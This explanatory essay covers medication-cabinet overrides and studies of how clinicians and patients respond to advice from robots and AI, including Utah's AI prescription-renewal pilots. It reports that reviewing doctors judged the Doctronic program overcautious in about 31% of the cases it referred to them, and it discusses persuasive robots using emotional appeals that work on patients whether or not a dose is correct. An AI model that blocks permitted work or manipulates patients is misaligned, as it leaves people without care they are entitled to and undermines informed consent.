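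Said, Joosub and colleagues report in *Analyzing override patterns in profiled automated dispensing cabinets* that override rates vary and that there is no national standard for an acceptable rate. They counted 664 overrides in three months at a Saudi hospital, or 1.9% of removals. That was well below the hospital's 5% target, yet they judged many of the overrides inappropriate. The figures imply about 35,000 removals, so the hospital could have had around 1,750 overrides and still met its target.

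The Saudi total averages about seven overrides a day across all the cabinets studied. Vaught claimed 20 in three days for one patient, which is nearly the same daily rate. The figure is her own, and she gave it after she was in trouble, but if it is even roughly right, Vanderbilt's nurses were using an emergency function for ordinary care.

One hospital described by Drug Topics set a stricter goal of keeping overrides below 1%. It also wanted staff to link 40% of overrides to a doctor's order at first, and eventually 75%. The low first target suggests that most overrides had no linked order, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the patient was supposed to get the drug.

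A low override rate can also mislead, because some cabinets have no restriction to override, and removals from them would not appear in the rate. US veterans' hospitals use such cabinets mainly in outpatient clinics, where staff can take a drug before a pharmacist has seen the order and can enter "Floor Stock" in place of a patient's name. *Pharmacy Automated Dispensing Cabinets Need Improved Monitoring for Accountability over High-Risk Medications* (2025), a report by the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general, estimated that hospitals could not fully account for 10,900 of 23,500 removals under such generic entries, or 46%. The drugs were high-risk, though mostly not under the strictest legal controls. Of 137 local policies and guidance documents, 121 had no process for monitoring the use of generic entries.

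### Making the override harder to misuse

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US organisation that collects reports of medication errors, has published advice on overrides for years. Its *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Hospitals*, updated in 2026, still covers overrides, along with barcode checks outside inpatient wards.

ISMP's first recommendation is to keep the list of drugs available by override short. ECRI's *ISMP Publishes 2020-2021 Consensus-Based Medication Safety Best Practices for Hospitals* limits overrides to drugs that staff may need in an emergency, such as antidotes, life-sustaining drugs and treatments for acute pain or severe vomiting. Even then, staff should have an order first, which can be spoken. This works only if orders reach the cabinet promptly. Otherwise, nurses will press for more drugs on the list or keep a private supply.

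ISMP has also recommended since 2019 that staff type at least five letters of a drug's name when they search by override. Three letters would have been enough to distinguish Versed from vecuronium. Typing "VERSE" into a cabinet that showed only generic names would have returned no results, which might have prompted Vaught to try "midazolam" or ask someone. The two main manufacturers now offer the longer search, Omnicell since 2019 and BD since 2022, but each hospital has to switch it on.

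The five-letter rule can cause problems in an emergency, when a nurse may misspell a name or forget the rule. A Detroit emergency nurse quoted by the American Association for Physician Leadership found some names hard to spell at first, but thought the change made the cabinets safer. Five letters also don't distinguish every pair of drug names. ISMP's *Call to Action* cites research on lists of high-risk drugs in which the closest pair of names most often shared their first six letters. ISMP therefore wants cabinets that respond to each letter typed and require more letters until only one drug is left.

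Another safeguard is to have the cabinet ask about the patient. PSQH's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* points out that Vanderbilt classed paralysing drugs as high-risk but took no special precautions before a nurse removed one by override. ISMP advises hospitals to keep these drugs in sealed boxes or lidded drawers, and to make the cabinet ask why the nurse wants the drug and whether the patient is on a ventilator. These questions would probably have done the most to protect Murphey. The red box that Vaught saw applied to every override, so a nurse who used overrides daily had no reason to read it, much like the alerts that staff dismissed at UCSF. A question about a ventilator would make no sense to a nurse fetching a mild sedative for a patient who is awake. In an emergency, answering it takes a second or two.

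Hospitals can also require a second person to check the drug. The insurer MedPro's *Checklist* asks whether another licensed practitioner has to verify high-risk drugs taken by override. This would probably have worked at Vanderbilt, because the colleague who later took the bag from Vaught noticed within 15 minutes that the vial was not Versed. But the second person has to read the label independently. The new nurse standing next to Vaught was there to learn from her, and might well have agreed with whatever she said. Hospitals should probably limit this check to the few drugs that can kill quickly, since a nurse who has to find a witness for every painkiller will soon accept a signature from someone who hasn't looked.

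Finally, ISMP wants hospitals to review each override afterwards to check whether it was appropriate, whether the drug had been ordered and whether anyone recorded giving it. A review the next morning would have been too late for Murphey, but her care may already have involved a dozen or more overrides. A pharmacist who asked the nurses about those would have heard about late orders or drugs they could not find by brand name, and could have started to fix both problems.

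## Do clinicians reject bad advice from a robot?

At Vanderbilt, a nurse bypassed a restriction that was there for good reason, but staff also need to recognise when a machine is wrong. Researchers from MIT and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested this by having a robot give nurses and doctors both good and bad advice. The clinicians rejected 87% of the bad advice. That study first appeared in 2016, the same year that researchers at Georgia Tech reported that people in a smoky building followed a guide robot, including people who had just watched it lose its way.

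### A robot advising the nurse in charge

On a labour ward, a resource nurse assigns each patient a nurse and a bed or operating room. In *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care* (2018), Gombolay, Yang and colleagues asked 24 nurses and doctors to do this job in a computer simulation. Their first report, in 2016, covered 17 of them.

Each round lasted ten minutes and represented four hours on the ward. About every 70 seconds, either a computer or Nao, the small humanoid from the Manitoba experiment, interrupted with a suggestion, such as which nurse should take a new patient. Participants clicked to accept or reject it. The robot and the computer had the same synthetic voice, and the same text appeared on the screen, so they differed only in the robot's body and gestures.

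Each participant played four rounds, one with good advice and one with bad advice from both the robot and the computer. This within-subject design keeps the comparison from depending on whether one group happens to contain more trusting people. The two rounds of good advice came together, as did the two rounds of bad advice, and the order varied between participants. Nobody told participants whether the advice was good or bad.

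The good advice came from a program trained on about 3,000 decisions by seven other resource nurses. It compared possible assignments in pairs and recommended the one that came out ahead most often. For the bad advice, the researchers made the program recommend the one that came out worst. Some of these suggestions were impossible, such as putting a patient in an occupied room, and others were feasible but poor, such as giving a new patient to a nurse who was already looking after others.

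Participants could err by accepting bad advice, as automation bias would lead them to do, or by rejecting good advice. The second error matters too, because a nurse who rejected all advice would never be misled but would get no help either. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* describes algorithmic aversion, a tendency to stop trusting a program after seeing it make mistakes, even if it does better than humans.

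### How much bad advice got through

Participants accepted 188 of the robot's 208 good suggestions (90%) and 26 of its 204 bad ones (13%). They accepted 176 of the computer's 203 good suggestions (87%) and 21 of its 214 bad ones (10%). Chance could easily explain the differences between the robot and the computer, so there is no sign that a robot's body made clinicians easier to mislead. A moderate effect is still possible, because the data, if every decision is treated as independent, are compatible with people accepting the robot's bad advice from 3 percentage points less often than the computer's to 9 points more often.

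These results are good, but they probably make the clinicians look more careful than they would be on a ward, because some of the bad advice was very easy to spot. If half of it was impossible to follow and participants rejected all of that half, they accepted about 22% of the feasible bad suggestions.

Although participants rejected most of the bad advice, nearly all of them could still have made a mistake within an hour. Each participant received about 17 bad suggestions from the two advisers and accepted two of them on average. If everyone had the same chance of accepting a bad suggestion each time, 87% of participants would have accepted at least one.

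The paper's counts also show what happened when the quality of the advice changed midway. The table combines the robot's advice with the computer's.

| Round | Bad advice accepted | Good advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First | 14 of 99 (14%) | 15 of 97 (15%) |
| Second, same quality as the first | 9 of 112 (8%) | 9 of 108 (8%) |
| Third, just after the change | 16 of 100 (16%) | 16 of 106 (15%) |
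| Fourth, same quality as the third | 8 of 107 (7%) | 7 of 100 (7%) |

Participants made about twice as many errors in their first round with a new quality of advice as in their second. They seem to have judged during the first round whether the advice was any good, then relied on that judgement in the second. Two rounds of good advice hardly made them more likely to accept bad suggestions. They accepted 16% of them after those two rounds, compared with 14% at the start.

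On a real ward, bad advice would be mixed with good, and staff could not tell which was which from the previous ten minutes. The higher rates of 14% to 16% are therefore the better guide to what would happen there, and even they may be too low.

The researchers instead concluded from the change that a robot's body may help people adjust. Participants who had just switched to bad advice accepted 17.6% of the computer's bad suggestions, while those in a second round of bad advice accepted 6.7%. The rates for the robot, calculated from the counts, were 14.3% and 9.6%.

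This is weak evidence in the robot's favour. The paper reports a 3.6% probability that chance would produce an increase as large as the computer's, but that figure covers only increases. Including decreases, as the paper does for its main comparisons, raises it to about 7%. The computer's increase was only 6 points bigger than the robot's, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. Nao's manufacturer paid for part of the research, which is another reason to wait for an independent replication.

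Participants rated their trust in the advisers at 5.17 out of 7 after good advice and 3.22 after bad, with almost no difference between the robot and the computer. But they liked the robot more, and the quality of its advice had less effect on how deceptive or suspicious they rated it than it did for the computer. Gombolay and colleagues find this tolerance encouraging. It would help a hospital keep a useful robot in service after an occasional mistake, but it could also delay the first complaint about a robot that had started to go wrong.

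The robot advised on how to direct staff, so the experiment is relevant to other workplaces as well as hospitals. However, the participants played the manager and had formal authority over the ward, while the robot had none. Accepting its advice was therefore not obedience, and their error rates are not comparable with the obedience rates in the experiments with a robot boss. A warehouse worker who gets an assignment from a program is in the position of the simulated nurses whom the robot suggested reassigning, who could not accept or reject its advice. The result is reassuring for that worker only if a human supervisor sees the program's suggestion first and has time to reject it.

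### Three hours on a real ward

The researchers then took a Nao robot to a working labour ward. Its camera photographed the whiteboard where staff list patients, rooms and nurses, and software read the handwriting. In earlier tests the software had recognised about 84% of handwritten names, so during the pilot it displayed its readings for staff to confirm.

Over three hours, a doctor, a resource nurse and a labour nurse asked the robot ten questions, such as where to move a patient. Seven exchanges worked, and three failed because of background noise. The robot gave advice only when somebody pressed a button on a laptop and asked for it, which was much less intrusive than the interruptions in the simulation.

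The pilot showed the equipment could work, but nobody tested whether staff would catch bad advice. A program that misreads one name in six could recommend a nurse who is already busy, and the recommendation would sound just as sensible as a correct one. The resource nurse thought new nurses could use the robot to practise making these decisions. Although they would have the most to learn from it, they would also be the least likely to notice its mistakes.

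### Following a guide robot through smoke

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment with volunteers who were mostly college students. A robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, controlled by a hidden researcher, led them to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read an article. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice.

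The researchers then filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit up in red. It pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building instead of the doorway they had entered through, which was marked with exit signs.

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* reports that all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier. Ubergizmo (2016) adds that 30 people took part. The researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons and another two stayed in the room, so 26 of the remaining 28 followed the robot.

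In follow-up conditions, the researchers made the robot's failures more obvious. For several volunteers, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter said it had broken down. It directed others towards a dark room blocked by furniture during the emergency.

R&D World reports that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot's directions, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, so 11 of the 16 in the follow-ups did. Gombolay and colleagues write that every participant followed the robot, but that was true only of the main experiment.

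The volunteers had some reason to follow the robot. There was smoke in the hallway they had come through, and a robot that is bad at finding a conference room may still be able to lead people to an exit. The dark room is better evidence of misplaced trust, because people could see that it was an unpromising way out and some went towards it anyway. But the follow-up groups were small, and the total of 11 combines different kinds of failure.

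The researchers concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly show when they are malfunctioning, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*. Their follow-up suggests that showing a malfunction may not be enough, because some volunteers followed the robot once it was moving again even though an experimenter had told them it was broken.

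### Wrong advice from software

In more recent trials, clinicians received wrong advice from software on a screen rather than a robot. These trials are relevant to robots mainly because the Boston clinicians accepted bad advice from the robot and the computer at similar rates.

In experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), physicians chose how many doses of a drug to give to patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to it. Most gave these patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them. This kind of mistake can be hard to notice, because a physician who treats one group more will see more apparent successes in that group.

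The physicians' attitude to AI made no difference, and neither did how reliable they thought the system was. A hospital therefore could not identify the staff most at risk by asking them how much they trust computers.

A 2026 pilot study, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, found a similar gap between opinions and behaviour. The participants, mostly nurses, trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied on AI advice fairly little and followed correct advice more than incorrect advice. Wrong advice can still make cautious people less accurate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes what is probably the same study and reports that participants were significantly less accurate with incorrect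 advice than without AI.

Wrong advice sometimes causes only a small measured loss of accuracy. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people interpreting X-rays, accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points when the AI was wrong and rose by 13.4 points when it was right. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong. If software like this were wrong in one case in ten, the figures for all participants imply that accuracy would still rise by about 11.6 points on average. A hospital could reasonably use it, but the patients whose X-rays it got wrong would be worse off than without it.

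Doctors also lose little when the software is usually right. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists read cases with and without AI. Accuracy fell after AI help in 32 observations (0.6%), and the reader met the strict definition of adopting an AI mistake in only 12 of those. The trial did not include deliberately wrong advice, and the percentage covers all observations, including those where the AI was right. It therefore measures how often AI help did harm overall, but does not show that pathologists are good at catching the AI's mistakes.

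Doctors' use of chatbots raises the same problem. A 2026 study is titled *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. It cites a randomised trial of automation bias in physicians trained in "AI literacy". *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports, apparently about the same trial, that physicians using a language model showed significant automation bias even when the model was wrong.

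The training therefore did not fully protect the physicians. It may have helped somewhat, but the trial can't show how much because every physician had received it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors may get more benefit from a language model if they have had such training. That work concerns overall performance, which can improve without doctors getting any better at spotting the model's errors.

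Explaining the advice does not reliably solve the problem either. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

### Expertise, time pressure or a button?

The Boston clinicians differed from the Georgia Tech volunteers in at least three ways that could explain why they resisted bad advice. They were experts, they had not been frightened by smoke and an alarm, and they were prompted to accept or reject each suggestion with a button.

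Gombolay and colleagues favour expertise as the explanation. Nurses and doctors know how a labour ward runs, while students in an unfamiliar building know little about its exits. Good evidence shows that expertise helps, but not always enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

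| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop overstates the harm wrong suggestions did compared with working alone, because right suggestions probably raised the scores in the middle column. Still, very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, so expertise alone can't explain why the clinicians in Boston did so much better.

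Training in the specialty had a bigger effect in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation of breast imaging with 20 residents. The odds ratio for being misled by wrong advice was 0.09 for senior residents compared with junior ones. If wrong advice misled junior residents half the time, it would mislead senior residents about 8% of the time. An effect this large from so few people is likely to shrink in a bigger study, which the authors partly acknowledge by calling for larger studies.

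The Georgia Tech researchers suggested that their robot became an authority figure that people were more likely to trust under the time pressure of an emergency. But the Boston participants were also under time pressure, as they had to manage four hours of ward work in ten minutes. They typically answered each suggestion about two seconds after the voice stopped.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, tested time pressure more directly. Medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, wrong advice made them abandon a correct judgement. The 560 include assessments where the AI was right, so the rate among wrong suggestions must have been higher. Wrong advice overturned correct judgements about as often with time pressure as without it, though the resulting estimates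 seemed further off when the experts were hurried. This comparison is only descriptive, because the researchers had too little usable data for their planned statistical test.

Some of the Georgia Tech team had also studied time pressure in online experiments. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked people to find their way out of a virtual maze twice and to decide before each attempt whether to use a guide robot. In one experiment, 106 people could lose a bonus of up to a dollar if they were slow. In the other, 129 people had 60 seconds to escape from a simulated emergency.

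After a robot had failed on the first attempt, 42 of 60 people chose it again when money was at stake, but only 31 of 60 did in the emergency. When the robot had performed well in the emergency, 29 of 30 chose it again. The lower rate after a failure suggests that a deadline and an emergency are not enough to make people follow a failed robot.

People may respond differently to a robot in a real fire than in a virtual one. At least 13 of the 31 people who went back to a failed robot in the virtual emergency gave curiosity as a reason, and few people would follow a robot out of curiosity in a burning building. Wagner, in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, argues that people in emergencies tend to be tense and confused, and react to a robot without considering how well it has performed. If he is right, fear matters more than time pressure, and a nurse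 in the middle of a resuscitation might behave more like the Georgia Tech volunteers than like a colleague arranging beds in a simulation.

The button is the easiest difference to copy. It made rejecting advice as quick as accepting it, and participants didn't have to argue with anyone. In the smoke experiment, nobody asked the volunteers whether they wanted the robot's help, and refusing it meant finding their own way out. The virtual mazes also partly support this explanation, because people had to choose and about half stopped using the failed robot in the emergency. But participants had the same explicit choice in the experiment with the bonus, and 70% of them kept using the failed robot.

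The 2026 pilot study with nurses is stronger evidence against relying on the button, which lets people object but doesn't give them a reason to. Participants could also accept or reject each recommendation, but they accepted half of the wrong ones, compared with 11% for the two advisers in Boston.

How easily people could check the advice seems to explain the results better. The Boston participants could see in a simulation whether a room was occupied and how many patients each nurse had. The nurse study suggests that people may accept a recommendation because it seems plausible, saves effort or is difficult to verify. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people are more likely to defer to an algorithm when its output is harder to check. In Georgia Tech's main experiment, the volunteers could not see where the robot's route led, and only obvious errors during the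 emergency made people question its directions.

Expertise would then matter mostly because it helps people see that something is wrong. This fits the large difference between junior and senior radiologists, and the two telephone experiments, in which nurses were far more likely to refuse an overdose when they knew the drug.

The San Francisco overdose doesn't fully fit this explanation, because the nurse noticed that the dose was strange and still gave it. In Boston, nobody else had approved the robot's suggestions, so participants who rejected one were disagreeing only with a machine. A nurse with an approved order would probably refuse a wrong dose less often than the Boston participants rejected bad advice, even if the error were just as easy to see.

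## Patients told by a robot to take their medicine

The clinicians who rejected a robot's bad advice in Boston could usually see what was wrong with it, but a patient usually can't because she doesn't have the order in front of her. She may also be too ill to argue. Researchers in Toronto tested what makes a robot persuasive, and others in Helsinki asked people to judge a robot that medicates a patient against his will. Neither group had a robot tell a real patient about a changed dose, so their results apply only indirectly to hospital patients.

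### A robot that helps and a robot in charge

Some care-home residents refuse their medicine, and a staff member may then spend 10 to 20 minutes persuading them to take it. In *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick*, Shane Saunderson tells Hopkin that a robot that took over this job would need to be persuasive.

Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, tested whether a robot persuades people better as a helper or as the one in charge. They used Pepper, the humanoid from the Polish file-renaming experiment, and 32 participants aged 18 to 41. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that they randomly assigned half the participants to a robot in each role.

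When Pepper was in charge, it called participants into a room with nobody else in it, asked them to sit down and ran the session. Saunderson watched through a camera and saw that most looked uncomfortable for the first 30 seconds to two minutes. When Pepper was a peer, Saunderson ran the session himself and said the robot was there to help.

The tasks tested attention and memory. In one, participants listened to a string of directions, such as up, left and down, and then said which square of a grid they had reached. They gave a first answer, Pepper suggested another, and they gave a final answer. The researchers measured how much the suggestion influenced the final answer.

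According to University of Toronto Engineering, participants did three tasks twice, first with financial rewards for correct answers and then with financial penalties for wrong ones. Cosmos' *Beware the robot bearing gifts* instead describes a friendly Pepper that paid people and an authoritative one that fined them. The university's version is more likely, because the paper's abstract treats the robot's role and its control of money as separate factors.

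Popular Science reports that Pepper was about 60% persuasive with both men and women when it acted as a peer. When it was in charge, it was about 45% persuasive with women and 25% with men. These figures probably measure how far people's answers moved rather than how many people changed them, because the magazine also reports that most people changed their answers to follow the robot's hints when it was in charge. The percentages are rough because only 16 people, and fewer of each sex, saw the robot in each role.

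Pepper was also more persuasive when it offered rewards than when it threatened penalties. Saunderson and Nejat relate this to prospect theory, which holds that people tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain and take them when they stand to lose. Participants may have seen the robot's answer as the safe choice. But if everyone did the rewarded tasks first, they may also have become more confident in their own answers by the time the penalties began.

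The paper suggests that people may have resisted the robot in charge because they did not accept it as a legitimate authority, found it domineering, or felt that it threatened their autonomy. On legitimacy, Saunderson told Popular Science that people need to share goals with an authority and trust it to reach them, and that most participants had probably never met a social robot. A threat to autonomy might also explain why men resisted more. Saunderson found a review of 70 studies in which men tended to be more defiant towards authority, but he called this explanation a bit speculative.

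The presence of a human could also explain much of the difference. When Pepper was a peer, Saunderson was in the room, had introduced the robot as a helper and asked for its opinion. When Pepper was in charge, participants were alone with it. If people mostly defer to the humans behind a robot, as the earlier experiments suggest, Pepper may have been more persuasive as a peer mainly because Saunderson backed it. Testing a third group alone with a peer robot would show whether the backing or the role mattered more. If the backing did, a medicine robot that arrives with a nurse will be more persuasive than one that comes alone, whatever either robot says.

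### When a persuasive robot is wrong

Saunderson advises designers to make robots collaborative, not dominant. That may get more people to follow a robot's advice, but it makes patients safer only when the advice is right. According to Cosmos, the robot in the Toronto experiment was always right, so participants who listened to it did better. The experiment therefore could not show whether a friendly robot is also better at persuading people to make mistakes.

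Suppose 1,000 patients doubt a dose, and the dose is wrong for 100 of them. Suppose also that a friendly robot persuades 60% of doubters to take it and a bossy one persuades 35%, whether or not the dose is correct.

| Robot | Correct doses taken | Wrong doses taken |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 540 | 60 |
| Bossy | 315 | 35 |

The friendly manner adds 225 correct doses and 25 wrong ones. That might be a good trade for a mild laxative, but it would be terrible for a strong opioid. In either case, patients still can't find out whether their own dose is wrong.

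During the 10 to 20 minutes a care worker spends trying to persuade a reluctant resident, the resident may mention that the tablets make her dizzy, or that they used to be white, and the worker can go and check. A robot programmed only to overcome the refusal would miss these warnings.

In an earlier study, Saunderson found that emotional appeals worked best. Popular Science reports that people were more likely to help a robot that said it would be sad if they didn't, although they knew it had no such feelings. A hospital should not let a robot talk about medicine this way, because the appeal would work just as well for a wrong dose. Young (2021), one of the Manitoba researchers, warns in *Danger! This robot may be trying to manipulate you* that human-like robots can be "dangerously persuasive".

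Asking patients what they think of a robot would not reveal how readily they obey it. Goldie Nejat told Popular Science that older adults in hospitals, care homes and their own homes complied with all of a robot's requests, then typically said that they had enjoyed it but that the robot was not for them. In *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), one participant thought the robot was not persuasive at all and still followed all three of its suggestions. Participants in that study also agreed that a robot would be more persuasive if it had more information about them, and access to a patient's record would give it a great deal.

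Some people resist a robot's mistakes. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, a 2026 study, looks at what helps students reject a social robot's incorrect solution to a maths problem. The study relies on the robot's arguments to persuade students and tries to minimise other influences, such as authority and liking. Those influences would be present at the bedside, where the hospital has endorsed the robot and the patient can't work out the right dose herself.

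### Judging a nurse who forces a patient

The clearest evidence that people object to a robot's authority over medicines comes from their reactions to stories. *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, by Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, reports four experiments and interviews with 30 care-home residents. The abstract gives 2,150 participants for the experiments, but the samples listed in the paper add up to 2,103 people recruited and 1,883 analysed.

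Participants in the experiments read about a patient in 2035 who refuses his medicine. A doctor has told the nurse to make sure the patient takes it, because he might otherwise be in danger. The nurse, who is either a human or a robot, has information suggesting that the medicine isn't absolutely necessary. In some versions the nurse medicates the patient by force, and in others the nurse disobeys the doctor and leaves him alone. Each participant read one version and rated the nurse's conduct on ten items, on a scale from 1 to 7.

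People judged forced medication more harshly when a robot did it. In the first three experiments, the robot scored 0.56 to 0.97 points lower than the human for the same act, and the pattern was the same in the fourth. When the nurse left the patient alone, people generally approved of the robot and the human about equally. Overall, they preferred leaving him alone to forcing him.

The researchers then changed the story to test other explanations:

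- Describing the nurse as competent or incompetent did not remove the difference, so people were not simply assuming that robots are bad at the job.
- The difference also remained whether the patient was alive or dead the next day, although people judged every decision more harshly if he had died.
- Replacing the human doctor with an AI did not make people any harsher towards a robot that used force. They were more approving of a nurse who disobeyed the AI, especially if that nurse was also a robot.

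However, when the story described a human nurse as incompetent, people preferred her to follow the order to force the patient to take the medicine. Colleagues who think the same way might ignore a correct objection from a nurse with a poor reputation.

The University of Helsinki's *Can robots have morals?* says that people accepted forced medication by a human nurse. The paper supports the weaker claim that they were less critical of forced medication by a human nurse than by a robot.

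These are moral opinions about someone else, and they don't show what a patient would do. The readers knew that the medicine was not strictly necessary, which a real patient usually doesn't know. The patient in the story had also already refused, whereas someone who finds an extra tablet in her bag may be unsure whether to object. A patient could disapprove of a robot giving orders and still swallow the tablet. Similarly, nurses who answered Hofling's questionnaire said they would refuse to give an overdose that nurses on a ward set out to give. A robot is also far more likely to repeat a request than to use force, and Laakasuo and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's objections to a care robot depended partly on whether it repeated the request or used force.

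The interviews are more useful for deciding what a robot should say. The residents, aged 69 to 97, heard only the version in which a robot used force. Many were so troubled by the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot a robot was involved. Some thought force by a human would be worse, because a human would know what she was doing. Others pointed out that a human nurse could at least explain herself or ask the doctor what the order meant. One 91-year-old woman said of the robot, "I don't know if the doctor has actually ordered it or something."

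She is right to have this doubt about an unfamiliar dose. It is easy to settle if the robot can name the doctor and connect her to someone who can confirm the order.

### Prescriptions renewed by AI in Utah

Some patients in Utah already deal with an AI program before getting their medicine. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (January 2026) described the state's scheme with Doctronic, a health technology company, as the first state-approved one in the country to let AI legally take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not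 plan to intervene.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to a year. The program may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start or change a treatment. Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The program then checks Surescripts, a source of electronic prescription records, for a more recent prescription. Without this check, a patient whose doctor had just halved the dose could use the old bottle to renew the higher dose.

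Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that an AI program could renew prescriptions for 190 common medicines for a $4 fee, excluding painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. Doctors were to review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine before the program renewed that class by itself. But in October 2026 a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

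The results after five months support keeping that review. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the program recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information first, such as laboratory results. Without the review, six or seven of every 100 requests would have led to a renewal that a doctor would have held back. The program referred the remaining 28% of cases to doctors, who thought it was overcautious in 31% of them.

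The disagreements would not necessarily have harmed patients. About three months into the scheme, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic's analyses rated the disagreements as a minor-to-moderate risk at worst. But the reviewing doctors worked from information the program had gathered, so they could have missed anything it failed to ask about. They may also have deferred to its recommendation, as clinicians did in several of the experiments with wrong advice.

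The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. According to TechTarget, it asked the state to suspend the scheme because a renewal requires someone to reassess the patient. For example, a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but the program can't, according to one view quoted by Drug Topics (2026). The state kept the scheme but dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

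Utah announced more pilots in October 2026. One, run by August AI, also renews prescriptions and may not change a dose, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Another, run by Nolla Health, lets a program choose among eight acne treatments applied to the skin. HealthDay reports that a doctor will review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before the program sends them, and the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly, after it sends them. From then on, a doctor will check at least 10% once a month, so up to 90% may never be reviewed by a doctor. The risk is small with acne treatments, but a patient taking a heart drug would need a much earlier check.

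Patients in these schemes could easily misunderstand who made the decision. Each Nolla prescription will carry a clinician's name, although no person writes it. Doctronic's agreement protects a named prescriber who relies on the program and has no direct contact with the patient. Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI, how to contact the company and how to complain to the state. It does not have to tell them how to reach a clinician about the medicine, and HealthDay advises patients to ask for a way to do so.

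### What the robot should say

Neither Doctronic's program nor August AI's may change a dose, so if either tells a patient to take a different one, she should stop and ask. In a hospital, doses change all the time and the patient needs more help. Suppose the robot in the opening example brings two evening tablets of lisinopril instead of one. It could say:

> "Your evening lisinopril has gone from one 10 mg tablet to two. Dr Novak ordered this at 11:00 today because your blood pressure is still high. If you weren't expecting it or have any doubts, leave the tablets in the bag and press the green button to speak to a nurse. It is safe to wait until 22:00."

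The times, the reason and the limit on waiting would come from staff. The robot should not make up any of them.

The notice tells patients what changed by giving the old and new doses in tablets, because patients count tablets and few know their dose in milligrams. For a medicine the patient took before admission, the old dose should be the one they took at home. Pablo Garcia, who swallowed 38½ tablets in San Francisco, would have heard that he normally took one. The software also has to compare the bag with the current order. If the doctor changed the dose after the robot packed the bag, the robot should keep the drawer shut and call a nurse. Otherwise it could announce the new dose while handing over the old one.

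The notice should say who ordered the dose, when and why, so that the patient can compare it with what she remembers. If Dr Novak told her at 11:00 that he was lowering the dose and the notice doesn't match, she will know that something is wrong. The reason helps in the same way, especially if she has been told that her blood pressure is too low. But naming a doctor may make her less willing to object, as it did for the nurses on the telephone, so the notice should name a doctor only if that doctor made the decision. If a program chose the dose and a doctor approved it, the robot should say so.

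Patients who doubt a medicine should be able to call a person by pressing a button, which is easier than explaining the doubt to a robot. The person who answers must be able to see the order and the reason for it, and should not just read the label back. If nobody answers within a few minutes, the system should alert another member of staff. It should also record each question so that the pharmacy can see whether several patients doubt the same medicine.

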